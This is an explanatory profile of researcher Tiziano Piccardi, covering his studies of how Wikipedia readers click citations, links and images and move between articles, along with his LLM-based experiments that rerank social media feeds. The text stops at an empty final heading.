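# Tiziano Piccardi: research on Wikipedia readers and social media feeds

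## Career, collaborators and current position

Tiziano Piccardi is a computer scientist and assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He studies how people use large online platforms, mainly Wikipedia and social media, and how designers might improve them. During his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, he used Wikipedia's access records to find out what readers click and how they move between articles. As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, he built software that reorders people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) and, with colleagues, used it to test whether hostile political posts change how people feel about the other party.

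The Wikipedia research relies on server logs, the records a website keeps of each page request. By sorting one reader's requests by time, a researcher can see which articles that reader opened and in what order. Logs record what huge numbers of people chose to do on their own, but nobody randomly assigned those readers to do one thing or another, so it is hard to tell causes from coincidences.

Piccardi's work on X uses field experiments, which are randomized experiments run in the setting where people normally act, in this case the participants' own feeds. A feed is the list of posts that a social media platform selects and orders for a user. His software uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, to assess within seconds what each post expresses.

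### Early work and a start-up

According to his homepage, Piccardi spent time at HP Labs in Palo Alto and Xerox Research in Grenoble during his studies. The earliest paper he lists on the page, from 2014, presents a tool for managing customer service sites where customers answer one another's questions, with software and human managers sharing the work.

He also co-founded Widerun, a start-up that combined virtual reality with indoor cycling. Its product was a base station and a steering unit that attached to an ordinary bicycle, as Engadget reported in *Widerun turns your bike into a virtual reality machine* (2015). The rider wore an Oculus Rift or Samsung Gear VR headset and pedaled through virtual American cities or the Alps. The company sought to raise $30,000 on Kickstarter, according to VentureBeat's *widerun brings virtual reality to indoor cycling*.

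### EPFL and the section recommender

By 2016 Piccardi was teaching at EPFL. He taught Applied Data Analysis there until 2020 and won the school's Teaching Excellence Award for the course. His doctoral adviser was Robert West of the Data Science Lab, who coauthored nearly all of his Wikipedia papers. His thesis, *How We Use Wikipedia* (2022), is a study of readers through their navigation traces, the sequences of pages that individual readers load.

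Piccardi's first Wikipedia paper was about editors rather than readers. *Structuring Wikipedia Articles with Section Recommendations* (Piccardi, Catasta and colleagues, 2018) aimed to tell editors which sections an article lacks. At the time, 37% of English articles were stubs, too short to cover their subject, and more than half of all articles had one section or none, not counting generic ones such as "References". A newcomer who wants to expand a stub about a town has to know what articles about towns usually contain. Coauthor Leila Zia worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia.

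Borrowing headings from articles with similar wording worked badly. The top suggestion matched a heading in the test article only 20% of the time, because two articles can share a vocabulary without being about the same kind of thing. For example, the article about the town of Stanford, California, reads much like the one about Stanford University, so the system proposed a section on student life for the town. The team also tried collaborative filtering, which is used to recommend products to people based on what similar people liked, treating articles as the people and headings as the products. Precision stayed below 0.2%. An average article has about three and a half sections, which gives the method very little to match on.

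Counting headings within categories worked much better than the text-based method. Wikipedia's editors sort articles into categories, such as "university towns in the United States". For a category C and a heading S, the system computes P(S|C), the share of articles in C and its subcategories that contain S. It then adds up each heading's scores across all the article's categories and ranks the headings by total. For Lausanne, the top five were history, demographics, economy, education and politics. The text-based method had produced history, sports, awards, medal summary and statistics.

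Wikipedia's categories do not form a clean hierarchy. For example, editors put people, organizations and events in the category "Stanford University", which sits beneath a category of schools, so a naive program concludes that they are all schools. To fix this, the team looked up each article's type, such as person, place or event, in DBpedia, an external database, and checked how far each category concentrated on a single type. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. A high value means that one type dominates. Removing the most mixed 5.7% of categories eliminated many of the false paths.

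On articles held back for testing, the top suggestion matched an existing heading 57% of the time, and the top twenty recovered 80% of the headings. Piccardi and colleagues argue that these figures are too low, because the test counted "Prizes" as an error where the article had "Awards" and penalized good suggestions for sections that nobody had written yet. They therefore asked people to judge the suggestions. Eleven experienced Wikipedia editors accepted 89% of the first-ranked suggestions, and 43 paid crowd workers accepted 96%. For the top ten suggestions, acceptance was 72% or 81%, depending on the group, and the paper's abstract reports the higher figure as "about 80%".

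The system only made recommendations, and an editor was to screen the list and write the sections. The simple counts had the advantage that an editor could defend a choice by pointing to what similar articles contain. The team hoped to build the recommender into Wikipedia's Visual Editor.

### Working with Wikimedia's private data

The 2018 study used only public files, including Wikipedia's articles and category network. Most of Piccardi's later Wikipedia research depends on records of who reads what, which are not public.

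Wikimedia Research, the Wikimedia Foundation's research team, handles access to such records and seldom grants it to outsiders. In *Create an archive of requests for private data access or technical support*, an entry in the Foundation's public task tracker, staff say they regularly receive unsolicited requests and decline all but the rare proposal that closely fits the organization's priorities. A successful proposal leads to a formal collaboration with paperwork on both sides. When the computer scientist Jure Leskovec joined a project on readers, for example, Foundation staff asked for a nondisclosure agreement and a memorandum of understanding before the team looked at plots and examples of page traces together.

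According to its *Collaborators* page, Wikimedia Research requires all formal collaborations to make their code, data and publications open access, though the reader logs they start from stay private. Wikimedia Research has listed Piccardi, with Stanford as his affiliation, among its collaborators under a nondisclosure agreement, so the arrangement outlasted his doctorate. West and Akhil Arora, another researcher at EPFL, appear on the same list.

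The Wikimedia Foundation protects readers' privacy first by deleting data. Its *Data retention guidelines* let it keep records of the articles people browse for at most 90 days, and after that only in aggregate, if at all. It publishes exceptions, such as when it kept de-identified reading data on pandemic-related articles for longer during COVID-19, with an end date of March 1, 2021.

Researchers strip the logs further before they analyze them. Piccardi, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Characterization of How Readers Browse Wikipedia*, describe the procedure they applied to four weeks of logs from the English edition:

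- They threw out the page requests of anyone who logged in or edited during the period, since such activity could tie a reading history to a named account.
- They threw out all requests from any country that had even one day with fewer than 300 page loads, because a reader in a small crowd is easier to pick out.
- They replaced each reader's IP address and browser description with a hash, a scrambled code computed from the two, and then deleted the originals along with any detailed location.

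These steps removed about 3% of the data. For each page load, the remaining data were the code, the article's title, the local time, whether the reader used a phone or a computer, and the address of the page the reader came from.

The privacy protection limits the research. Because the code identifies a connection and a browser, someone who reads on both a phone and a laptop looks like two readers, and two people with identical browsers on the same office connection can look like one. The 90-day limit also prevents other groups from later repeating the whole analysis on the original logs. They have to work from the published code or aggregate counts, or make their own agreement with the Foundation.

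### Coauthors on Wikipedia

West, Piccardi's former adviser at the university, is also a research fellow at the Wikimedia Foundation. Miriam Redi, Piccardi's point of contact at Wikimedia Research, coauthored his studies of what readers click. Giovanni Colavizza worked on the first of these, about citations (Piccardi, Redi et al., 2020), and on its successor, about links to outside websites.

Martin Gerlach, a researcher at the Foundation, is Piccardi's main collaborator on reading paths. He coauthored the large study of browsing, a paper on unusually long reading sessions and one on the daily rhythms of reading. Arora also coauthored the browsing study and is first author of a related paper on whether artificial reading paths can replace private ones, which matters in practice because few people can see the logs.

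### Stanford

After EPFL, Piccardi moved to the human-computer interaction group at Stanford, where Michael Bernstein advised him. By 2023 he was publishing with the group. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, published that year, had thirteen authors, including all five of his later collaborators on the X experiment.

The team was deliberately interdisciplinary because the project needed people who could build the software and people who could measure feelings. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) identifies its members. Piccardi, the first author, created the browser extension, and Bernstein, a professor of computer science, was the senior author. Martin Saveski of the University of Washington and Chenyan Jia of Northeastern University were co-first authors. Jeffrey Hancock is a professor of communication at Stanford,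 and Jeanne Tsai is a professor of psychology there. A post that Piccardi shared on Bluesky describes the experiment as an expansion of an earlier prize-winning paper that Jia had led with Michelle Lam.

The US National Science Foundation, the Swiss National Science Foundation and a Stanford grant for AI research paid for parts of the X experiment. Piccardi also held personal fellowships from the Swiss National Science Foundation and from Stanford Impact Labs, a university program for research on social problems. The Stanford Impact Labs profile *Tiziano Piccardi* dates its fellowship to 2024–2025 and describes a project on both access to open knowledge on platforms such as Wikipedia and the effects of AI-based social media curation on problems such as polarization.

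At Stanford he also studied language models themselves, in two papers with Myra Cheng as first author. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Diyi Yang, 2023) examines researchers' use of LLMs to simulate survey respondents or members of a social group. It tests whether the simulated answers differ from the model's default answers, and whether those answers exaggerate traits associated with the group at the expense of the topic. GPT-4's simulations were most likely to be caricatures for political and marginalized groups and on general, uncontroversial topics. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Kristina Gligorić, Piccardi and Dan Jurafsky, 2024) measures how far a text describes a technology as if it were human. It hides the technology's name in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". Scores in research papers rose over time, and news headlines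 scored higher than the papers they reported on.

### Johns Hopkins

Piccardi announced on Bluesky on June 2, 2025 that he was joining the computer science department at Johns Hopkins. The department welcomed him that October as one of nine new tenure-track faculty members. He is also a member of the university's Data Science and AI Institute. The Italian Scientists and Scholars in North America Foundation (ISSNAF) lists him as a 2025 finalist for its Mario Gerla Award.

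In November 2025 Piccardi advertised for doctoral students to start in fall 2026, and around the turn of the year he advertised for postdoctoral researchers interested in human-AI interaction and the design of online platforms. In spring 2026 he taught the department's introduction to human-computer interaction.

The papers he lists for 2026 continue both lines of research but focus more on feeds. One is a practical guide for researchers who want to run their own reranking experiments. Three others, with Stanford colleagues, are about ranking feeds by values and finding out what people want from their feeds. A fifth, with West and Arora, maps links to Wikipedia from across the web.

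## What readers click in a Wikipedia article

Wikipedia requires that readers be able to check an article's facts against reliable sources. Editors therefore add numbered footnotes, each leading to an entry in a list of references at the bottom of the page. About 80% of those entries link to the source itself. Researchers knew little about whether readers follow these links until Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded what readers of the English edition did with them.

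An ordinary server log would not have recorded most of this, because a click on a link to a newspaper sends a request to the newspaper's server, and hovering over a footnote may not send a request at all. The team therefore used a Wikimedia tool that records events in the reader's browser. It logged clicks on links in the reference list, on other outside links, on footnote numbers (which jump down to the list) and on the arrows that jump back up. It also logged any hover over a footnote that lasted more than a second, long enough to open a pop-up with the text of the reference.

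The main data cover four weeks, from March 24 to April 21, 2019. The team also used four weeks of data from September and October 2018 for one comparison over time. For the 2019 period, they kept all 96 million interactions with footnotes and links, but only a third of the page loads because of limits on computing infrastructure. That third was 1.5 billion, so there were about 4.5 billion page loads in total. The team excluded bots and anyone who logged in or edited.

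### Clicks on references

A link's click-through rate is the number of times readers clicked it divided by the number of times a page displayed it. In the citation study, Piccardi and colleagues calculated a similar rate for whole pages. They measured the share of visits in which the reader clicked a reference, counting only visits to articles with at least one linked reference. Repeated views of an article in the same browser tab counted as one visit.

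In spring 2019, readers clicked a citation in 0.29% of visits to Wikipedia articles. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Of the 24 million web addresses that articles cited, 93% received no clicks during the month studied.

Readers more often looked at a reference without opening it. Desktop readers hovered over a footnote on 1.4% of visits. Most mobile devices have no hover, so mobile readers tap the footnote number instead. After a footnote click, the next recorded event was a click on a reference 34% of the time on desktop and 0.5% on mobile.

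Readers clicked on references more often in lower-quality articles. Wikimedia's automatic grader sorts articles into six levels, from "stub" to "featured article", and a low grade was the strongest predictor that a visit would lead to a reference click. But better articles also tend to be longer and more popular, with more references, and any of these differences could be the real cause.

The team used propensity score matching to compare high-quality and low-quality articles that were otherwise similar. They estimated each article's likelihood of being high quality from its topics, length, popularity and number of citations. They then paired high-quality articles with low-quality ones that had almost the same estimated likelihood and whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Across the resulting 198,000 pairs, the two groups had, on average, the same mix of those characteristics. The low-quality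 articles still drew more clicks at every level of popularity.

In this result, "quality" mostly means whether an article had an infobox (the summary table in the corner of many articles) and how many images and sections it had. Length is one of the grader's most important inputs, but the matching held it constant. The comparison provides little evidence about accuracy.

Longer articles also had lower click-through rates, averaging 0.27% against 0.68% for short ones in 683,000 matched pairs. People who look up short, obscure articles might be more interested in sources, so the team also compared 120,000 articles with their own earlier versions. These articles had grown between the two logging periods while staying about equally popular. The longer versions drew fewer clicks, and the difference became statistically significant once an article had grown by 17%. Because the longer version was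 always the later one, a general decline in clicking over the winter could in principle produce the same result. But that decline should also have appeared in articles that barely grew, so length is the better explanation.

To study which types of source readers click, the team paired each clicked reference with the nearest unclicked one in the same page view, which holds the reader and the article constant. They collected 1.8 million pairs. Readers favored references about births, deaths, marriages and family, and those that mentioned 2019. They clicked less often on references about awards and career moves. In science and technology articles, they were more likely to click references containing words such as "free" and "pdf", and less likely to click those naming JSTOR, a library of mostly paywalled journals. These tendencies are weak. Given one clicked and one unclicked reference, a model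 using all the words would identify the clicked one only about 55% of the time.

Readers clicked most often on links to Google, largely because of Google Books. Next came doi.org, which leads to scholarly articles, and then newspapers and broadcasters such as the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the BBC.

### What a missing click means

Piccardi and colleagues think that readers open references when the article does not tell them what they want to know, and otherwise go no further than Wikipedia. This fits the results on length and quality, as well as the low interest in references for awards and career moves, since the article has usually already stated the fact.

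The logs are not enough to confirm this, however. A satisfied reader leaves the same record as one who gave up or never cared whether the article was right. Another reader may trust a claim because its footnote cites a respectable newspaper, without looking further. A click also does not show whether the reader read the source or found it convincing. The team acknowledges that clicks do not show readers' circumstances or how satisfied they were afterward, and proposes surveys and interviews to find out.

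There is some evidence that readers of medical articles trust sources without opening them. *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia* (Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues, *eLife*, 2020), which Piccardi coauthored, used the same kind of browser records from March 22 to April 22, 2019. It compared articles maintained by WikiProject Medicine, a group of volunteer editors, with the rest of the English edition. Readers of medical articles hovered over a link once every 121 page views, against once every 204 elsewhere, and clicked footnote numbers more often. But they were 35.5% less likely to click through to an outside site, doing so once every 228 page views, against once every 147.

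Maggio and colleagues suggest that these readers use references to check the article rather than to read further. The text of a reference gives the journal and the date, and often shows whether the source is a review of earlier research. A doctor or medical student can judge a good deal from that. Paywalls may also discourage clicks, since only about a fifth of the research citations were labeled "freely accessible", although the team found no evidence that labeled links got more clicks.

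Part of the gap has more ordinary explanations. Maggio and colleagues compared unadjusted averages, and the medical articles were 70% longer than the others; length alone is associated with fewer clicks. The researchers also counted clicks on every kind of outside link, including the very popular links to official websites, which a company or university has but a disease does not.

### Official websites and the value of traffic

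*On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2021) uses the spring 2019 data again, this time to study all outside links. Readers clicked them 43.1 million times in the four weeks.

This time the team calculated a click-through rate for each link separately, which gives much smaller numbers. Readers clicked outside links 43.1 million times in about 4.5 billion page views, or roughly once every 104 views (0.96%). Articles with outside links had about twelve each, and dividing 0.96% by twelve gives 0.08%, the average the team reports for a single link. For the same reason, references have a rate of 0.03% here and 0.29% in the earlier paper, though both figures describe the same month.

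| Location of link | Share of outside links | Clicks | Average click-through rate | Median time before click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| References | 56.0% | 14.2 million | 0.03% | 52 seconds |
| Article body | 39.5% | 16.2 million | 0.14% | 35 seconds |
| Infobox, all links | 4.5% | 12.5 million | 0.90% | 19 seconds |
| Infobox, official links only | 0.8% | 9.8 million | 2.47% | about 20 seconds |

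An official link leads to the website of the article's subject, such as a company's homepage. These links made up less than 1% of links but received 23% of the clicks. Infoboxes' position near the top of the page explains only a little of why their links are clicked more often, because links in the top fifth of the article text had a click-through rate of just 0.20%.

Among articles of similar length and popularity, readers clicked official links most often in articles about businesses and educational institutions, and least often in articles about places and television. The highest click rates were for file-sharing and pornographic sites. Readers clicked through to Library Genesis, a site that shares books and papers, on 47% of visits to its article.

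Piccardi and colleagues found that readers clicked official links most often in articles they had reached almost entirely from outside Wikipedia, mostly from search engines. The researchers call Wikipedia a "stepping stone" to other websites in these cases and suspect that it supplies links that search engines hide. They took the 15 popular articles with the highest click rates and searched Google for the articles' names from the United States and Germany. Six of the official sites were missing from the top ten results in at least one country. The team calls this evidence small-scale and anecdotal, and ran the searches about 18 months after the clicks.

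The team also estimated what the owners of these websites would pay Google for the same number of visitors. They sampled 3,600 official links, spread equally over 57 topics. For each link, they assembled eleven search terms that its owner might advertise on, using the article's title and ten suggestions from Google's planning tool. They then used Google's forecasting tool to estimate the average cost of a click, which was $1.10 for American Airlines and $0.79 for Coursera, which offers online courses.

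Weighted by how often readers clicked each link, the mean cost per click was $1.37 and the median $0.73. For 9.8 million clicks a month, that comes to $13.4 million using the mean or $7.2 million using the median. The yearly range is $84–156 million, compared with the Wikimedia Foundation's annual revenue of around $110 million at the time. The topics with the largest monthly totals were North American subjects ($1.9 million), business and economics ($1.3 million) and biographies ($1.3 million), with some overlap because an article can have several topics.

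These sums estimate what it would cost to replace the clicks, and nobody has offered to pay them. Piccardi and colleagues describe this part of the paper as speculative and ask why website owners would buy clicks they already get for free. Many people who click the link to American Airlines would presumably have found the airline without Wikipedia, so losing the link would cost the airline less than the estimate. The click counts are more reliable, though they cover only one month in one language.

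### Clicks on images

Readers click images far more often than references. In *A large scale study of reader interactions with images on Wikipedia* (2022), Rama, Piccardi and colleagues analyzed the English edition from March 1 to 28, 2021. They could measure image clicks from server logs alone, because enlarging an image sends a request to Wikimedia. Readers clicked an image on 3.5% of visits to illustrated articles (5.0% on desktop and 2.6% on mobile).

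Rama and colleagues point out that this is about ten times the rate for references. But clicking an image opens a larger version on top of the article, while clicking a reference takes the reader to another website.

Readers clicked most on images of outdoor scenes, vehicles and works of art, and on images near the top of the article. They generally clicked less on images with faces, which surprised the team because earlier research on photo-sharing sites had found that faces attract people. In little-read articles about people, however, images with faces drew slightly more clicks, perhaps because readers want a closer look at someone they do not recognize.

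The team also looked at previews, the pop-ups that show an article's opening text when a desktop reader hovers over a link to it. Among articles matched on length, number of edits and number of incoming links, readers were less likely to open the full article when the preview contained an image. Rama and colleagues infer that the image had already met part of the reader's need, again treating the lack of a click as a sign that the reader had seen enough. They did not test whether the image helped readers learn more, a question that *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* (2024) later studied.

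### Who links to Wikipedia

Piccardi has also studied links from other websites to Wikipedia. Finding out what kinds of sites these are requires sorting huge numbers of them by subject, in any language. Lugeon, Piccardi and West (2022) built a model for this in *Homepage2Vec*. They trained it on an April 2021 copy of Curlie, a web directory in which volunteers file sites under headings such as "Business" or "Science". The model uses only a site's homepage, including its text, links, address and a screenshot, and gives the probability that the site belongs to each of 14 categories.

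The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. The model scored 0.90 when half the test sites for each category belonged to that category. It scored 0.63 when the categories appeared in their real proportions, with some of them rare. Some of that drop came from gaps in Curlie, whose volunteers usually file a site under a single heading. When Lugeon and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel 807 sites, the number of labels rose from 836 to 2,088, and many of the model's apparent errors turned out to be correct.

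*Web2Wiki* (Veselovsky, Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to a February 2021 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found 90.8 million links to Wikipedia in 2.7 billion pages, from 1.68% of all web domains. More than half pointed to the English edition, and the rest of the analysis covers only those.

Veselovsky and colleagues compared 10,000 domains that link to Wikipedia with 10,000 random ones. News, science and society sites were overrepresented among the linking domains, and business and shopping sites were underrepresented. Commercial sites that linked to Wikipedia were more likely than others to do so in standard text such as a footer, for example to explain what a cookie is. Overall, 91% of the links were in a page's main content.

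To find out why people add these links, the team read 500 randomly chosen pages and sorted each link by purpose. About 95% sent the reader to Wikipedia for an explanation or background. Only 5% used Wikipedia as evidence for a claim or as the source of an image or quotation. The sample is small, but the difference is large. The result applies only to the open web, because Common Crawl leaves out Reddit, Quora and other sites that require an account. The team notes that people on those sites often link to Wikipedia to support an argument, so the share of links that serve as evidence could well be higher there.

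## How readers move between Wikipedia articles

Piccardi's studies of clicks treat each visit to an article separately, but in other work he has followed readers from one article to the next. The largest such study, which he and colleagues published in 2023, covers 6.52 billion page loads of the English edition from March 1 to 28, 2021. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on surveys, laboratory tasks, small groups of volunteers or aggregate counts of clicks.

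### From server logs to navigation traces

A server log mixes the requests of everyone using the site, so researchers have to rebuild each reader's path. Piccardi and colleagues first grouped the requests by the anonymous code that stands for one connection and browser, which gave them 1.47 billion "readers". They dropped any code with more than 2,800 page loads in the four weeks, because many people probably shared it. Then they sorted each reader's requests by time.

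The next step uses the referrer, the address of the page a reader came from, which the browser normally sends along with each request. It shows whether the reader followed a link in another article or arrived from elsewhere, such as a search engine. Here is an invented example of one reader's evening:

| Time | Article opened | Where the reader came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20:00 | Coffee | Search engine |
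| 20:02 | Caffeine | Link in "Coffee" |
| 20:03 | Ethiopia | Link in "Coffee" |
| 20:10 | Tea | Search engine |
| 22:00 | Lisbon | Search engine |
| 22:05 | Green tea | Link in "Tea", still open in another tab |

Navigation trees are one way to represent this evening. Every arrival from outside Wikipedia starts a new tree, and every click on a link adds a branch from the article that contained the link. This reader produced three trees: "Coffee" with branches to "Caffeine" and "Ethiopia", "Tea" with a branch to "Green tea", and "Lisbon" alone. Trees have no time limit, so "Green tea" belongs with "Tea" even though the reader opened them almost two hours apart.

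The other way is a time-ordered list, which the team calls a reading sequence. It includes every article the reader opened, however they got there, and ends when the reader stays away for more than an hour and then returns from outside. The same evening gives two lists, the first with "Coffee", "Caffeine", "Ethiopia" and "Tea", and the second with "Lisbon" and "Green tea".

Trees show how people use Wikipedia's links, while lists show what they read in one sitting. The one-hour cutoff is a convention from earlier research, but Piccardi and colleagues note that their data would also support a cutoff of about four minutes, because after a longer pause readers are more likely to reach their next article from outside Wikipedia than through one of its links.

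### What readers did in March 2021

The logs yielded 3.7 billion trees and 2.51 billion lists. Most contained only one article (78% of the trees and 68% of the lists). But Wikipedia has so many readers that tens of millions of sessions reached ten page loads or more.

Sessions that began with articles about entertainment were longer than those that began with science. Trees starting from articles about films had a geometric mean of 1.38 page loads, compared with 1.10 for chemistry. (A geometric mean limits the influence of a few huge sessions.) Among trees of the same size, those about entertainment had more branches, while those about science and technology looked more like chains. Sessions were also longer in the evening and at night.

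Desktop readers had longer lists than mobile readers (1.54 page loads against 1.41), but the two groups' trees were almost the same size. So the difference comes mostly from desktop readers returning to Wikipedia from outside, rather than following more links.

These differences are averages and are weak predictors of what any one person will do. The team trained a model to predict whether a reader would go on to a second article, using the first article's topics, the device and the hour. Given one reader who continued and one who stopped, the model would correctly pick the one who continued about 61% of the time.

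Readers often moved between Wikipedia and the rest of the web. Of all page loads, 48% came directly from a search engine and 36% came from another Wikipedia article. When someone opened two different articles within an hour, they reached the second from outside Wikipedia 35% of the time. Among readers who used a search engine to get to their next article within ten seconds, 56% had just been on a page that linked to it, so they had no need to leave Wikipedia.

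Readers also tended to stop following links at low-quality articles, and average quality dropped sharply at the last page of a tree. To check whether the layout of Wikipedia's links could explain the drop, the team simulated readers who clicked links at random. The drop did not appear when these readers stopped after a preset number of steps, but it did when they stopped at the rates seen in real traffic, so it depends on where people choose to stop.

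Piccardi and colleagues suggest that readers abandon a path when it no longer looks promising. A simpler possibility is that readers stop because they have fewer links to choose from, whatever they think of the article. The quality score largely reflects an article's structure, and the last article in a tree also tended to have fewer outgoing links. The study does not separate these explanations. It does show that people who stopped following links had not necessarily stopped reading, because the lists had no similar drop at the end. Many presumably went on to another article through a search engine or an earlier tab.

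### How this differs from navigation games

Much of what researchers knew about movement through Wikipedia came from games such as Wikispeedia, which West helped create. A player starts at one article and tries to reach a given target by clicking as few links as possible. Players usually go first to a hub, a general article with many links, and then move toward the target's subject in smaller and smaller steps.

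Piccardi and colleagues did not find this pattern in the logs. Ordinary readers usually entered at a popular article with many links, moved to one with fewer, and then kept to articles with about that many. The difference in subject between one article and the next shrank at first, then grew again before they stopped.

In a game, the researcher knows what the player wants and whether they found it, which the logs don't show. But players have to use links, while actual readers can search again, and most never click a link at all. Games are therefore better evidence of how well people can find a route than of how they normally read.

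### Artificial paths from public data

Few researchers can see the private logs, but the Wikimedia Foundation publishes a monthly clickstream, which counts how often readers went from one article to another. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, points out that the name is misleading, since in the industry a clickstream usually means the full sequence of pages each person visited. To protect readers, the Foundation also leaves out any pair of articles with ten or fewer clicks in the month.

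In *Wikipedia Reader Navigation* (2022), Arora, Gerlach, Piccardi and colleagues tested whether artificial paths made from these counts could stand in for real ones. They used data from March 2021 in eight languages, including 811 million real paths of two or more articles in English.

For each real path, they created an artificial one with the same starting article and the same length. At each step, the program chose the next article with a probability equal to its share of the clicks:

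P(next article is j, given current article i) = clicks from i to j ÷ all clicks from i

If 300 of 1,000 recorded clicks from "Coffee" went to "Caffeine", the program went there 30% of the time. Each step depended only on the current article, so a path that reached "Coffee" from "Ethiopia" had the same chance of going to "Caffeine" next as one that came from "Breakfast".

The team then compared real and artificial paths on the same practical tasks. In one task, a model predicted the next article a real reader would open. In another, the team used the paths to judge how closely two subjects were related, and checked the answers against people's ratings. A third task was to sort articles by topic. The table also includes paths from the complete clickstream, with the rare pairs left in, and paths made by choosing links at random. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

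| Task and language | Real paths | Complete clickstream | Public clickstream | Random links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next article, English | 0.369 | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.017 |
| Next article, Persian | 0.388 | 0.361 | 0.270 | 0.050 |
| Relatedness, English | 0.769 | 0.764 | 0.749 | 0.771 |
| Relatedness, Persian | 0.665 | 0.595 | 0.541 | 0.677 |
| Topics, English | 0.628 | 0.597 | 0.586 | 0.625 |
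| Topics, Persian | 0.589 | 0.571 | 0.549 | 0.600 |

The public clickstream came within about 15% of the real paths on all three tasks in English. On a fourth task, predicting which new links editors would add the following month, the public clickstream's top 100 predictions were slightly better than those from real paths in English but more than 20% worse in Japanese and German.

Random clicking did about as well as real reading on the relatedness and topic tests, so a method can score highly on them without reproducing what readers do. Predicting the next article is the better test because random clicking fails it almost completely.

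Arora and colleagues conclude that the privacy filter reduces accuracy more than the program's lack of memory does. For predicting the next article, this is true in Persian and Polish, which have less traffic and so lose more article pairs to the filter. In the other six languages, including English, most of the loss already occurred with the unfiltered clickstream.

Artificial paths also become less accurate as they get longer. The English ones drifted 11% too far from the starting subject after three steps, 29% after five and 69% after nine. This affects few readers, since three-quarters of the real paths had only two articles and 0.5% had ten or more. But it makes the clickstream a poor source for studying long sessions.

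The team copied the starting article and length of each path from the private logs. Researchers without access to those logs also have to estimate these from published totals, or let the program decide when to stop. Letting the program decide lowered the English score for predicting the next article from 0.316 to 0.288.

Even so, the results give the Foundation a reason to share less data. If public counts are good enough for a project, researchers don't need individual reading histories, which can reveal a person's illness or politics. Arora and colleagues still consider the logs necessary to study repeat visits, the use of several tabs, or the time and place of reading, because the clickstream doesn't include this information.

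### Very long sessions

People often say they fell into a "wiki rabbit hole" when they look up one fact and end up, many clicks later, on something unrelated. In *Going Down the Rabbit Hole*, Piccardi, Gerlach and West (2022) looked for such sessions in the March 2021 logs. They counted a tree as a rabbit hole if the reader had clicked through at least ten articles in a row, and found 8.97 million, or 0.24% of all trees. The median session had 18 page loads and lasted about 16 minutes from the first to the last.

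Many of these readers were moving through a series. Infoboxes often link to the previous and next item, such as an election or a season of a television show. The most common path, taken 850 times, went from Winston Churchill through the later British prime ministers to Boris Johnson, skipping only Edward Heath. Other readers seem to have been testing the well-known claim that clicking the first link in each article usually leads to "Philosophy". More than 20,000 sessions ended on that page, more than on any other.

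Long sessions made up a larger share of sessions at night. On mobile devices, they were 0.34% of sessions starting around 3 a.m. and 0.17% of those starting around 3 p.m. Long sessions were more likely to begin with entertainment, sports, politics or history than with science or medicine.

Most readers stayed closer to their starting subject than random clicking would have taken them. The team compared each path with a simulated one that started at the same article and took the same number of random clicks. By a standard measure of spread, real readers strayed little more than half as far from their starting subject as simulated ones. The result held when the team removed all sessions without branches, so series such as the prime ministers do not explain it. A minority of readers, though, strayed roughly as far as they would have by clicking at random.

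The definition affects these results. The team counted only unbroken chains of links, so it excluded anyone who opens thirty tabs from a single article or spends all night on Wikipedia but searches for each new subject. It may therefore have selected people who stay close to one subject.

### Daily rhythms

In *Curious Rhythms*, Piccardi, Gerlach and West (2023) studied when people read about different subjects. Public page counts are recorded only in universal time, so they mix one country's morning with another's evening. The team used the private logs to convert each request to the reader's local time. They kept 3.45 billion arrivals from outside Wikipedia and left out clicks between articles, to capture what had brought people to the site.

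Nearly every article gets more readers at 9 p.m. than at 4 a.m. because more people are awake. To remove this effect, the team took the share of an article's readers who came in a given hour and divided it by the same share for Wikipedia as a whole. A result of 2 means the article was twice as popular in that hour as its overall readership would predict. They did this for 439,000 articles with at least 1,000 page loads each.

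Articles about chemistry, physics and mathematics were most popular during working hours, those about films and television in the evening, and those about video games and internet culture at night. Articles about food became more popular around mealtimes. Most articles fell somewhere along a continuum rather than into separate "day" and "night" groups.

The reader's country mattered more than the device or the topic. For example, the rhythm in the United States was almost the reverse of Spain's. But people in Spain who read the English edition may be unusual, so this is weak evidence about how people in Spain read Wikipedia in general. The full model explained only 18% of the variation, and the data come from four weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people's routines had changed.

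### Tools for comparing links and topics

Two of Piccardi's other projects deal with the articles themselves. Editors write in a code called wikitext, which Wikipedia's software turns into the page that readers see. The software also fills in templates, reusable blocks that can add links the editor never typed. The Foundation's public copies of old articles contained only the wikitext, so Mitrevski, Piccardi and West (2020), in *WikiHist.html*, rebuilt the finished pages for 580 million versions of 5.8 million English articles, from 2001 to March 2019. For each version, their program found the templates as they were at the time.

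More than half of the links between articles were missing from the wikitext, and readers clicked them as often, on average, as the others. A researcher who uses only wikitext would therefore misjudge which links readers could follow. Even the later study of artificial paths used the 229 million links found in wikitext, although the finished pages contain over 400 million, according to its introduction. WikiHist.html is also incomplete, because Wikipedia removes the whole history of any page it deletes.

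The second project compares articles across languages. *Crosslingual Topic Modeling with WikiPDA* (Piccardi, 2020) represents an article by the things it links to instead of by its words. Wikidata, a database connected to Wikipedia, gives each concept the same identifier in every language, so a French and a Japanese article about coffee can be compared directly. WikiPDA first estimates which links an article is missing, then finds topics, which are sets of concepts that often occur together. Human judges found these topics more coherent than those from a standard word-based method. Piccardi used WikiPDA to compare the subjects that 28 language editions emphasize, and the browsing study used it to measure how far readers had moved from their starting subject.

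### Piccardi and West's account of readers

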